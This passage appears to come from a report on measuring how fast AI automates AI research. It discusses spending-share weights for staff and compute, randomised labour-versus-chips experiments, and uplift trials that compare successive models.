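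Spending data would be particularly useful because economists can use them to estimate how fast research effort is growing. Cunningham and colleagues calculate this as the average growth of staff, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI agents, weighted by each one's share of spending. They found no public data on spending for agents, and the missing figure affects the estimate. If algorithmic efficiency, staff and experiment compute all triple in a year while compute for agents grows a hundredfold, the return to research effort is 0.97 when agents account for 1% of spending. It is 0.76 when they account for 10%, which makes the feedback loop about a fifth weaker. Even with these data, spending shares would reflect only what a company believes each input is worth, and the company may be wrong.

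Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised experiment that would test those beliefs by giving some teams extra labour and others extra chips. A company could save money by adding AI agents instead of people. If doubling labour raised output by 23%, the labour exponent would be 0.3, and if it raised output by 62%, the exponent would be 0.7. But research output varies a lot, and if the typical variation between teams is a factor of two, the company would need around a hundred teams in each group to distinguish the two results reliably. Measuring the same teams before and after the change would reduce that number.

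Uplift trials could compare work done with newer models to work done with older ones, rather than to work done without AI. Kwa suggests using such comparisons to estimate how quickly automation rises as models improve. Researchers would probably be more willing to take part if they could always use some AI. The trial would also measure how much each new model adds, which matters more to a forecast than the total help from AI. If a company repeated the trial with every major model, outsiders could see whether the gains were growing before the change appeared in benchmark trends.
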